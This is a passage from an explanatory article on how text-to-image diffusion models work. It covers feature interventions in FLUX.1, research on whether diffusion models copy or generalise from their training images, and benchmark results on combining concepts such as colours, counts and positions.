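The graph's features did better on colour than features that were often active with the red feature, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects. That gap was 7.9 points using one annotator's labels, but 2.5 points when a vision-language model did the labelling.

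Even the graph's features failed for the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where intervening on them destroyed the strawberry with all 30 random seeds. The model seems to use redness as part of making a strawberry, so the colour can't be removed without changing the rest.

The graph did better on two other models. The vision-language model judged the pictures, and the figures cover only cases where the original picture had the usual red. On FLUX.1 Dev, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9 per cent of pictures and destroyed 7.2 per cent of objects. The features most often active with the red feature gave the requested colour in 62.7 per cent and destroyed 31.3 per cent of objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 65.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 41.4 per cent for the most often co-active features, but even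 the graph's features destroyed a third of the objects.

### How the text's share falls

Attribution graphs also show when the text stream matters most. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps and calculated how much of the total contribution, ignoring signs, came from the text stream. They repeated this on the two other models at matching noise levels:

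| Noise level | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first step) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The two versions of FLUX.1 end up with almost the same shares, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium relies on the text for longer. The text's share would fall if the image's contribution grew, even if the text's own contribution stayed constant. Information from the prompt also counts as coming from the image stream once an earlier step has built it into the noisy latent.

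An intervention on FLUX.1 Schnell supports the idea that the text affects the picture early in generation. The researchers multiplied the text features for "cat" by −30 during either the first two or the last two steps. Early suppression removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, and late suppression removed it from none. This agrees with the experiments that switched prompts partway, and it narrows the cause to particular text features. The researchers didn't repeat this test, or the ones with dogs and bats, on the other two models.

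### When a strong intervention misleads

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so multiplying a positive activation by −60 gives the feature a value it can't normally have. Like a long step along a face direction, this can take the activations outside their normal range, and the later layers' response may then be poor evidence of how the model normally draws a dog.

Multiplying a feature by a large factor can also weaken everything else in the activation, because of normalisation. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to an activation, and everything else at that position adds up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Multiplying the feature by −60 gives its part a length of 60 and the whole vector a length of about 61. The next layer rescales the whole vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything else to about a sixth of its former strength. The dog could disappear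 because this weakened information about the dog that has nothing to do with the feature.

One of the DifFRACT experiments shows that the useful range of strengths can be narrow. For prompts with a red object on the left, Mazur and colleagues amplified text features for "right" and reversed those for "left". They tried four strengths, with 80 pictures at each. At 3, almost nothing changed. At 10, the red object was in the right half of 85 per cent of the pictures. At 30, 59 of the 80 pictures were damaged beyond recognition, and at 100, 74 were. This was the only experiment with a full range of strengths, and most of the others used 15 or more. Larger strengths can evidently work for other features, since the combined intervention on dogs still produced recognisable cats.

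A good check is to intervene on unrelated features as well and compare the results. The researchers did this for reflections in water and mirrors. Suppressing the main reflection feature often removed or weakened the reflection, while suppressing two features with about 1 per cent of its influence left all 85 pictures unchanged. But multiplying by −30 changes a weakly active feature much less than a strongly active one, so a fairer control would add a random vector as long as the change to the reflection feature.

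A feature can also have an effect that doesn't match its name. When prompts asked for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.4, and amplifying those for "four" raised it to 5.5. Amplifying features for larger numerals produced more objects, so the features seem to influence quantity in general more than they set an exact number.

### How much of the picture a graph explains

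An attribution graph explains one feature in one block at one denoising step, but a dog in the finished picture depends on many such features. The explanation is also incomplete. In graphs of image features, earlier features account for an average of 46 per cent of $h^*-b$, the part of the target's value that depends on the input. Another 30 per cent comes from the transcoders' errors and from features that the program didn't follow further, 12 per cent comes directly from the prompt's vectors and the noisy latent, and the rest is lost in simplifying the graph. In graphs of text features, earlier features account for an average of 84 per cent.

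The graphs also leave out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, which the effect of every intervention has to pass through before it appears in the image. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show that information about a dog moved from the text to a certain part of the image, but not why the model attended there.

Mazur and colleagues looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a hypothesis they could test. They report failures as well as successes. In one failure, a bicycle's wheels stayed round when they reversed the features for roundness. But they didn't choose their cases at random, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how often a graph for another animal, or for a face, would lead to an intervention that works.

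## Telling learned structure from stored training images

An experiment that turns a dog into a cat shows that certain features affect the picture, but not whether the model has learned what cats look like. The model might instead reproduce a photograph of a cat from its training set or combine parts of several. Its features and directions would then only select among stored pictures.

Stable Diffusion can't have stored all of its training images. Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns* gives the size of the training set as 160 million images. The denoiser has 860 million weights, or about five per image, while the latent of one image has 16,384 numbers. But the model could still have stored some of the images and built the rest from small pieces.

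### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

The denoiser's training error is smallest when its estimate is the average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one. During training, the only candidates are the training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, work out the consequences. If $x=z_0+\sigma\epsilon$ is the noisy picture and $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(n)}$ are the training pictures, the best estimate is

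$$\hat z_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,z^{(i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-z^{(i)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-z^{(j)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the squared distances from the noisy picture to three training pictures are 100, 104 and 110. At $\sigma=2$ the weights are 53, 32 and 15 per cent, so the estimate is a blend of all three. At $\sigma=0.5$ the nearest picture gets 99.97 per cent of the weight. Each denoising step also moves the noisy picture towards the training picture with the largest weight, which increases that weight, so the process ends at a training picture.

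A denoiser with the lowest possible training error could therefore only reproduce its training pictures. In a text-to-image model, it would average only the training pictures with the given caption, so if just one picture had that caption, the model would reproduce it. Diffusion models do draw new pictures, so something must keep them from reaching this minimum error.

### Two networks with no photograph in common

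In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) measured how many training pictures a network needs before it stops copying them. They shrank CelebA photographs to 80 × 80 pixels and trained small U-Nets, with 7.6 million weights and no text input, on sets of 1 to 100,000 faces. The network trained on one photograph removed noise well from that photograph but badly from others. With larger sets, the networks generally did worse on their training pictures and better on new ones. At 100,000 faces, the errors on training and new pictures were almost identical at every noise level.

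They then removed near-duplicates, trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs, and had both networks in each pair generate an image from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network drew a near-copy of a face from its own set, so the two results differed. With 1,000, the faces still resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks drew nearly the same face, and it didn't resemble the photographs in either set.

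To measure this over many faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues treated each picture as a long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the two networks' pictures from the same noise. They also computed it between each generated picture and the most similar photograph in that network's training set. As the training sets grew, the two networks' pictures became more similar to each other and less similar to the training photographs. Both changes matter, because similarity to the training photographs could also fall if the networks produced nonsense, and similarity between the networks' pictures could also rise if both training sets contained the same photographs.

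Aligned portraits share much of their light and shade, so even two different people can look similar by this measure. As a baseline, Kadkhodaie and colleagues also report the similarities of the closest pairs of photographs across the two sets. But comparing pixels can miss some overlap, because CelebA has many photographs of the same celebrities, and removing near-duplicates could leave different photographs of one actor in both sets. A face-recognition network could check whether the "new" face belongs to one of these people.

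The agreement isn't perfect. In one example, the two runs separated about midway and ended in different faces, which the researchers connect to Biroli and colleagues' theory of class commitment. The main result holds for other data and another architecture. Two much smaller networks, with 700,000 weights each, also drew nearly identical bedrooms after training on separate sets of 20,000 pictures. When trained on only 100 bedroom pictures, however, the U-Nets combined patches of them, so the suspicion of patchwork is justified for small training sets.

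With enough photographs, then, the result hardly depends on which ones the network was trained on. This doesn't guarantee that the result is right, because two networks with the same architecture can make the same mistakes. These networks were also tiny compared with Stable Diffusion, and the faces were in about the same place in every photograph.

### Ripples along the contours

To find out what lets the networks agree, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the Jacobian of the denoised picture with respect to the noisy one. Their networks have no additive constants, so the Jacobian at a noisy picture $y$ gives the denoised picture exactly:

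$$f(y)=\nabla f(y)\,y=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

The $e_k$ are the Jacobian's eigenvectors, which are patterns the size of the picture, and the network multiplies the amount of each pattern by $\lambda_k$. (This treats the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks.) A factor near 1 preserves a pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it as noise. If the clean picture $x$ were known, the best factor for a given pattern would be

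$$\lambda_k=\frac{\langle x,e_k\rangle^2}{\langle x,e_k\rangle^2+\sigma^2}$$

At $\sigma=1$, a pattern with a coefficient of 3 in the clean picture would get a factor of 0.9, and one with a coefficient of ⅓ would get 0.1. Wang and Vastola's formula for a Gaussian cloud has the same form, except that here the patterns change with the picture. On a noisy face, they look like ripples that run along the contours and fill the smooth areas between them, and finer ripples get smaller factors. The researchers call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

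Three experiments indicate that the networks tend to use these ripples whatever the pictures show. The first used artificial pictures made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which a basis of such ripples is known to be close to ideal. As the noise decreased, the networks' error fell at nearly the best possible rate. The second used pictures of a disk that varied only in position, size and brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns, one for each way the picture can vary, but the network also kept ripples along the edge and across the background, and performed worse than the ideal. In the third, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face picture in the same way. An ideal denoiser could undo the shuffling and perform as well as before, but the network performed much worse.

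The networks need relatively few photographs partly because their bias toward smooth areas and contours suits photographs. That bias would help with a teapot as much as with a nose, which limits what the networks' agreement shows about faces. Nothing in this analysis identifies an eye as an eye. Haas and colleagues did find directions that open the eyes, but they used a different Jacobian, taken with respect to the bottleneck.

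### Stopping before the copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, attribute much of the originality of generated pictures to how long the model is trained. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, and generated 10,000 pictures at each of many points during training. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

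In networks with 4 million weights, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per photograph in the set. At that rate, copying would start after 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and after almost 10 million with 32,768. With fewer than about 330 photographs, it would start before picture quality levelled off. Larger networks reached their best quality and began copying sooner.

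Larger training sets delayed copying even when every training step used the whole set, so that all the networks had seen each photograph equally often. The delay therefore can't be due only to the network seeing each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function the network has to learn. At low noise, the formula that copies switches abruptly from one training picture to another, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. For a long time the network therefore approximates a smoother function, close to the one it would learn from unlimited data.

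They also solved a simplified network exactly. Its first layer is random and fixed, so training is a linear process that learns different patterns at different speeds. With many more weights than training examples, these speeds fall into two separate groups. Learning the fast patterns reduces the error on both new data and the training data, while learning the slow ones reduces only the training error. If there are enough examples relative to the number of weights, the network can't copy them however long it trains.

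Both effects probably contributed to Kadkhodaie and colleagues' result. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through its data, so a set of 100,000 photographs got about 100 times as many steps as a set of 1,000. If the delay grows in proportion to the size of the set, the two networks should have reached the same stage. But 100,000 photographs of this size have at least 640 million pixel values, or 84 for every weight, which left the network little room to store them.

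Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with 1 to 16 million weights that didn't use captions, so their figure of 300 steps doesn't carry over to Stable Diffusion. The general idea might still explain why duplicated pictures are most at risk of being copied. If a photograph occurs hundreds of times in the training set, the network trains on it hundreds of times as often as on a picture that occurs once, and may learn to copy it while still generalising from the rest.

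### Building a picture from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain the originality by the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, and a network made of such layers computes its prediction at each position from a limited neighbourhood. They derived the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It resembles the formula that copies, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures:

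$$\hat z_0(p)=\sum_q w_q\,q_0,\qquad w_q\propto e^{-\lVert x_{\Omega_p}-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x_{\Omega_p}$ is the patch of the noisy picture around position $p$, $q$ runs over all the patches of that size in the training set, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of $q$. Two distant positions can follow different training pictures, and *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the result as a kind of mosaic of training data.

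In the simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one. The formula for whole pictures can produce only these two. The formula for patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any picture in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the patch centred on it. That includes black and white stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each patch match the middle one, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three do.

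The formula needs no training, except that Kamb and Ganguli set its patch size at each noise level to match a real network. The patches are large early in denoising and less than about five pixels across towards the end. They gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. On CelebA, the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.96 for a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, and 0.90 for a U-Net. The U-Net figure is for a version of the formula that compares each patch only with training patches from the same position.

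Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since Wang and Vastola's linear formula also predicts a face's colours and layout from the noise. More impressively, the patch formula reproduces individual mistakes. Networks trained on small pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula often produced them too from the same noise. When the patches are this small, each part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

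Of the two networks trained on CelebA, the ResNet drew poorly structured faces. Its prediction at each position depends on at most a 17 × 17 patch of the 32 × 32 image. The U-Net, whose neighbourhood can cover the entire image, drew better faces. The same-position formula still predicted these fairly well, although it has no rule relating the eyes to the mouth. Mouths are nearly always in the same place in CelebA, so it is enough to draw mouth-like patches there.

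A well-formed face from a network trained on aligned portraits is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the face as a whole. The network can produce one by matching each patch to its position and making neighbouring patches fit together. The large patches used early on can coordinate the overall layout without the network treating an eye as part of a face. The picture still isn't a collage in the usual sense, because a patch five pixels across holds little more than an edge or some shading that many photographs share.

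Stable Diffusion also has self-attention layers, which connect distant positions and so break the theory's assumptions. Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on a U-Net with self-attention, trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles. The median $r^2$ between the formula's predictions and the network's pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole pictures. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture looked like the predicted mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. Attention seems to make the object coherent, but the theory doesn't explain how.

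A claim that Stable Diffusion has learned whole-face structure needs evidence that local patches in fixed places can't provide. Hedlin and colleagues' landmarks are better evidence than a gallery of portraits because the landmarks moved with the faces when their position in the frame changed.

### How often large models copy

Large diffusion models copy some of their training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), they generated 500 images from each caption of the 350,000 most duplicated training examples, then looked for groups of near-identical images among the resulting 175 million. They found 94 direct matches and 109 near-matches with training images, according to Slashdot. Each count is about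 0.03 per cent of the number of captions.

The rate for ordinary prompts is probably lower, because the researchers chose the captions most likely to trigger copying. But their search would miss a picture that the model copies only occasionally or only in part. They also trained 16 small models without text, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. When they compared these with the training set, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6 per cent of the collection's 50,000.

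Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a less obvious form of copying that he calls a template verbatim, in which the model reproduces most of a training image but varies part of it. He extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, and reports that systems trained on data with duplicates removed still produce template verbatims. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) points out that whole-image similarity scores often miss such cases, because the varying parts lower the score.

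*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models copy less because their developers select the training data more carefully and remove duplicates. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is still the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copying, so there is no comparable count of such prompts for FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5. Fine-tuning, which often uses only a few pictures, can bring copying back. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that copying becomes stronger as the rank of a LoRA correction increases.

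### Is a copied picture stored in a few neurons?

If a few neurons stored each copied picture, deleting those neurons should delete the picture. Two methods seemed to confirm this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. NeMo removes neurons in the cross-attention layers that are unusually active on a memorised prompt. In certain other layers, Wanda removes the 1 per cent of weights that matter most for the prompt. After either method was applied, the original caption usually no longer produced the training picture.

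Kowalczuk and colleagues checked whether anything else could still produce it. Much as in textual inversion, they searched for text vectors that reduced the denoising error on the training picture, but they adjusted the text encoder's whole output and stopped after 50 steps. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network made for detecting copies, and counted a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten seeds scored above 0.7:

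| Model and input | Average similarity | Pictures reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original captions | 0.90 | 98% |
| After NeMo, original captions | 0.33 | 20% |
| After NeMo, searched vectors | 0.91 | 99% |
| After Wanda, original captions | 0.20 | 0% |
| After Wanda, searched vectors | 0.76 | 72% |
| Original model, searched vectors for pictures it had not memorised | 0.48 | 0% |

The last row shows that 50 steps were not enough to reproduce pictures the model had not memorised, and that doing so reliably took more than 500. This is evidence that the search did not simply write the memorised pictures into the text vectors, although these have room for a picture, with 59,136 numbers in all, more than three times as many as the latent.

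For one memorised picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the search from 100 random starting points. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting vectors were far apart. The activations they caused differed about as much as those for 100 different memorised pictures, so the two methods selected different weights for deletion depending on which vectors triggered the picture. The overlap between the sets of weights Wanda selected was below 0.6 in most layers.

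The researchers conclude that copied pictures are not stored in a small part of the model. The results clearly count against these two deletion methods, but they are weaker evidence about where the model normally stores the pictures, because the vectors found by the search may produce a picture by routes that no real caption uses.

Retraining all the weights worked much better. The researchers trained the model to produce pictures similar to the memorised ones, but different in detail, when given the vectors found by the earlier searches. New searches then recovered only 2 per cent of the memorised pictures. The Fréchet inception distance improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61, so the model's general ability to generate images doesn't seem to depend on these stored pictures. A model could therefore copy one photograph of a dog and also have learned what dogs look like.

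In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held on 4 November 2025 that an "infringing copy" must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had (Mondaq, *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*). Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

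### Checking a particular picture

Suppose Stable Diffusion has drawn a striking portrait of a dog, and someone wants to know whether it is a copy. There are three checks:

1. Search the training set for the most similar pictures, using a copy-detection network such as SSCD. Then repeat the search with parts of the picture, such as the dog without its background.
2. Generate many pictures from the same prompt with different seeds and look for ones that are nearly identical.
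3. Train two models on separate sets of pictures and compare what they draw from the same prompt and the same starting noise.

The first check requires access to the training data and a similarity threshold. Kowalczuk and colleagues used 0.7, but *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* gives 0.5 as the usual standard, so the same picture can count as a copy in one paper and as original in another. In the table above, pictures that were not copies averaged 0.48, which suggests that a similar subject alone can bring a score close to 0.5. Running the same search on real photographs of dogs that were not in the training set would help show how similar two independent pictures can be.

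Bonnaire and colleagues compared a generated picture's distance to its nearest training picture with its distance to the second nearest, which avoids a fixed distance threshold. But the test fails for pictures that are duplicated in the training set, which are the ones models copy most. If a model copies a photograph that occurs twice, the two distances are the same, so their ratio is 1 and the test misses the copy.

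The second check compares pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds, and doesn't need the training data. If the dog has the same pose, lighting and background every time, copying is likely. If one area changes while the rest stays the same, that suggests a template. High guidance also makes pictures more alike, so the check should include pictures from similar prompts at the same guidance scale. Varied pictures are evidence against copying, but the model may still copy a picture with a small share of seeds.

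The third check reveals the most about what a model has learned, but it takes by far the most computing. Comparing two published models won't work if both were trained on the same web pictures, because both could have copied the same photograph. Latent diffusion models must also share an autoencoder, or the same starting noise will represent different things in each model. A practical version would be to train two small models on separate collections of dog photographs, with the dogs in different parts of the frame. If both models drew nearly the same new dog from the same noise, neither could have copied it from its own collection. If the dog's position also varied with the noise, patches tied to fixed positions couldn't explain its shape.

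## Testing whether the model combines concepts as rules would

A model that copies no photographs could still have learned each kind of scene separately. It might draw brown dogs in red collars well because its training pictures contained many of them, but fail to draw a red dog in a brown collar. A system that followed rules would manage both, because it would combine the same parts in the same way. New combinations of familiar concepts therefore test whether the model combines concepts as rules would, which the quality and originality of its pictures can't show.

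### What a rule would guarantee

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a well-known argument about neural networks as models of the mind on such combinations. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property of thought systematicity. A symbolic system that represents "a dog bites a man" as BITES(dog, man) has this property automatically, because it can form BITES(man, dog) from the same three symbols and a rule that lets either noun fill either place.

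Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could be systematic. They objected that nothing about networks in general requires it, since one could also build a network that handles the first sentence and not the second. Networks alone therefore don't explain why thought is systematic. If someone designs a network that has to be systematic, they argued, the result is a symbol system that happens to run on a network.

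The guarantee covers only what a system can represent. A symbolic program with a poor drawing routine could represent a man biting a dog and still draw it badly.

### Binding "red" to "collar" with vectors

Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can carry this kind of structure, though not by simple addition. "A brown dog in a red collar" and "a red dog in a brown collar" contain the same four concepts, so adding the four vectors gives the same result for both. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990), he instead multiplied the vectors of the concepts that belong together and added the products.

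Let red be (1, 0) and brown (0, 1), and in a separate space let collar be (1, 0) and dog (0, 1). The tensor product of two vectors is the table of all products of their entries. The two descriptions then become different tables:

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{collar}+\text{brown}\otimes\text{dog}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{red}\otimes\text{dog}+\text{brown}\otimes\text{collar}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

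Multiplying the first table by the vector for "collar" gives (1, 0), which is red, and multiplying it by the vector for "dog" gives brown. The same method can bind "dog" to the role of biter and "man" to the role of bitten.

Retrieval is exact only because the vectors for "collar" and "dog" are at right angles. If "dog" were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the new table by "collar" would give (1, 0.6), which is red with a good deal of brown mixed in. A tensor product can therefore be as reliable as a rule when the vectors are at right angles, but its errors grow as the vectors overlap more. "Dog" and "cat" presumably overlap more than "dog" and "collar", so their colours should be easier to mix up.

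Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this still explains too little. They argued that "red" and "collar" are not parts of the table in the way words are parts of a sentence, and that a network that can form such tables need not treat them systematically. Vectors can bind concepts, but only experiments can show whether a trained image model uses them to do so.

Stable Diffusion has no built-in tensor products, but its text encoder could achieve something similar by including "red" in the vector at "collar", so that any image position attending to "collar" also receives the colour. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 this can happen in "a red collar" but not in "a collar that is red", because the text encoder passes information only from earlier words to later ones. If "red" reaches the image only through its own vector, each position receives a weighted average of colours and things that doesn't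 record which colour belongs to which thing.

### Leaving combinations out of the training data

Nobody can be sure which combinations are new to a model trained on the web. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, therefore trained small diffusion models on pictures they made themselves. Each picture showed one object with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). The prompt was a three-digit code with one digit per property, so a text encoder could not have caused any errors.

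The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight combinations, which were large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. Three of the missing combinations, such as small red triangles, differed from the nearest training combination in one property, while small blue triangles differed in two. Three simple classifiers judged the shape, size and colour of the generated objects, and the accuracy was the product of their three probabilities.

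The model learned the training combinations first. It drew the combinations at distance one correctly from around the 20th pass through the data, and small blue triangles from around the 40th. Until then it coloured these triangles red, the colour of most training objects. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned the combinations in order of distance.

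The last combination appeared suddenly, although the model had been learning the separate properties for some time. The researchers explain this with a simple calculation. If the model has a probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ properties at any step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P=\left[1-(1-p)^t\right]^n$$

With $p=0.05$, the probability of having learned one particular property is 40 per cent after 10 steps, 79 per cent after 30 and 95 per cent after 60. The probability of having learned all three is 6, 48 and 87 per cent. A test that requires everything to be right therefore shows almost nothing for a while and then a steep rise. (In the real model the properties weren't equally hard, and colour held up the rest.)

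So a denoiser can learn to draw combinations it has never seen, without anyone giving it a rule. But this depended on which combinations were in the training data. In another experiment, the only small objects were blue triangles. A learner that assumed each digit controlled one property would have worked out which digit meant "small", because the other training combinations showed what the first and third digits did. The model instead drew small triangles when the code specified small circles, and training it further on missing combinations didn't fix this.

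In a test on CelebA faces using gender, smiling and hair colour, the model again tended to produce combinations closer to the training data first. However, it produced one new combination before some of those it had trained on. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between men and women in the data.

### Abilities that prompts don't bring out

A denoiser may be able to make a combination even when an ordinary prompt for it produces the wrong picture. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for such abilities in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles.

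The researchers plotted each model's progress in a "concept space", with how often it got the colour right on one axis and how often it got the size right on the other. At first, the model responded to the new prompt by drawing something familiar, such as a large blue circle. Then its path turned sharply towards the corner where both colour and size were right. The first mistake depended on the pictures, because the model learned colour sooner when red and blue contrasted more strongly and size sooner when the sizes differed more.

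At the turn, the model still drew the wrong object. Park and colleagues tried two other ways to get a small blue circle: adding a vector for the missing concept inside the model, or exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. The ordinary prompt worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others.

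They also replaced the part of the network that processes the prompt in earlier versions of the model with the same part from the end of training. In runs where the ordinary prompt eventually worked, this let the model draw the small blue circle from about the same point in training as the other two methods did. Most of the later learning therefore seems to have connected prompts to an ability the denoiser already had.

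A model trained on CelebA without pictures of women in hats didn't generate such pictures from a prompt even after 2 million training steps, but adding vectors inside the model produced them.

Incomplete captions make such gaps more likely. As the researchers removed the word "red" from more of the prompts for red triangles, the prompt for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. With "red" missing from half of the prompts for red triangles, the exaggerated prompt succeeded after about 1,000 steps, while the ordinary one still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. People rarely write "red" in a caption for a strawberry, which may be why models struggle to draw strawberries in other colours.

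These results show that a network can have an ability it doesn't use when prompted. Both the ability and its use matter for systematicity, since we wouldn't call a person's thought systematic if they could think "a man bites a dog" only while a surgeon stimulated their brain.

### Colours, counts and positions in current models

GenEval, a set of short prompts whose results a detection program checks, was demanding when it appeared in 2023. The score has since risen from 0.61 to about 0.90 for recent models, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. *Mage-Flow* (2026) and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) break the scores down by skill. In the table, 1 would mean that every picture passed:

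| Model | One object | Two objects | Counting | Position | Two objects, each with its colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Z-Image-Base (2025) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) or 2 (2026) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The last row has two names because *Mage-Flow* reports these numbers for Google's Nano Banana Pro, and *SenseNova-U1.5* reports the same numbers for Nano Banana 2.

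Models draw a single named object about as reliably as a rule would. They are less reliable at giving each of two objects its own colour, even if they almost always draw both objects. But some of the recorded failures may be mistakes by the program that checks the pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval's program had rejected, and accepted 35 of the 41 rejected for counting and 29 of the 41 rejected for colour. GPT-5.5 can miscount too, but a one-point difference between the highest GenEval scores clearly doesn't show which model is better.

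GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports that Nano Banana Pro (officially Gemini 3 Pro Image) scores 0.97 on it for attributes, 0.96 for objects, 0.84 for position, 0.74 for counting and 0.47 for verbs. Of these skills, handling verbs is the closest to showing who bites whom.

Scores also depend on how a test is run. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports two scores for Qwen-Image on T2I-CoReBench's prompts with several relations, 65.6 from the official leaderboard and 80.0 from the paper's own evaluation.

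*GenOlympiad* has 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. An image gets credit on the strict score only if it meets every requirement:

| System | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | All nine skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1% | 11.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 12.5% | 33.0% |
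| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8% | 26.7% | 40.5% |

The evaluation leaves out pictures in which its tools couldn't locate the objects, so the systems were scored on slightly different sets of prompts. Even so, GPT-Image-2.5, which people liked best in Artificial Analysis' comparisons, met all the requirements on only about one prompt in seven.

The last row comes closest to drawing by explicit rules, because GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote a web page whose program drew the picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, which a denoiser has no obvious way to do. When Mazur and colleagues amplified the features for numerals in FLUX.1, they gained only rough control over the number of objects. But exact repetition doesn't ensure that each object is recognisable or in the right place, and GPT-6 Astra's programs failed most of the quantity prompts. Hu and colleagues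 also found the programs' pictures less pleasing.

### When another model does the reasoning

Many image generators use a language model to expand the prompt before generating the image. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can affect results by running Z-Image-Turbo with unchanged weights on original and rewritten prompts. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the GenEval prompts about 14 times as long, the score rose from 0.737 to 0.850. A smaller rewriter, with 7 billion parameters, also made the prompts much longer but raised the score only to 0.746.

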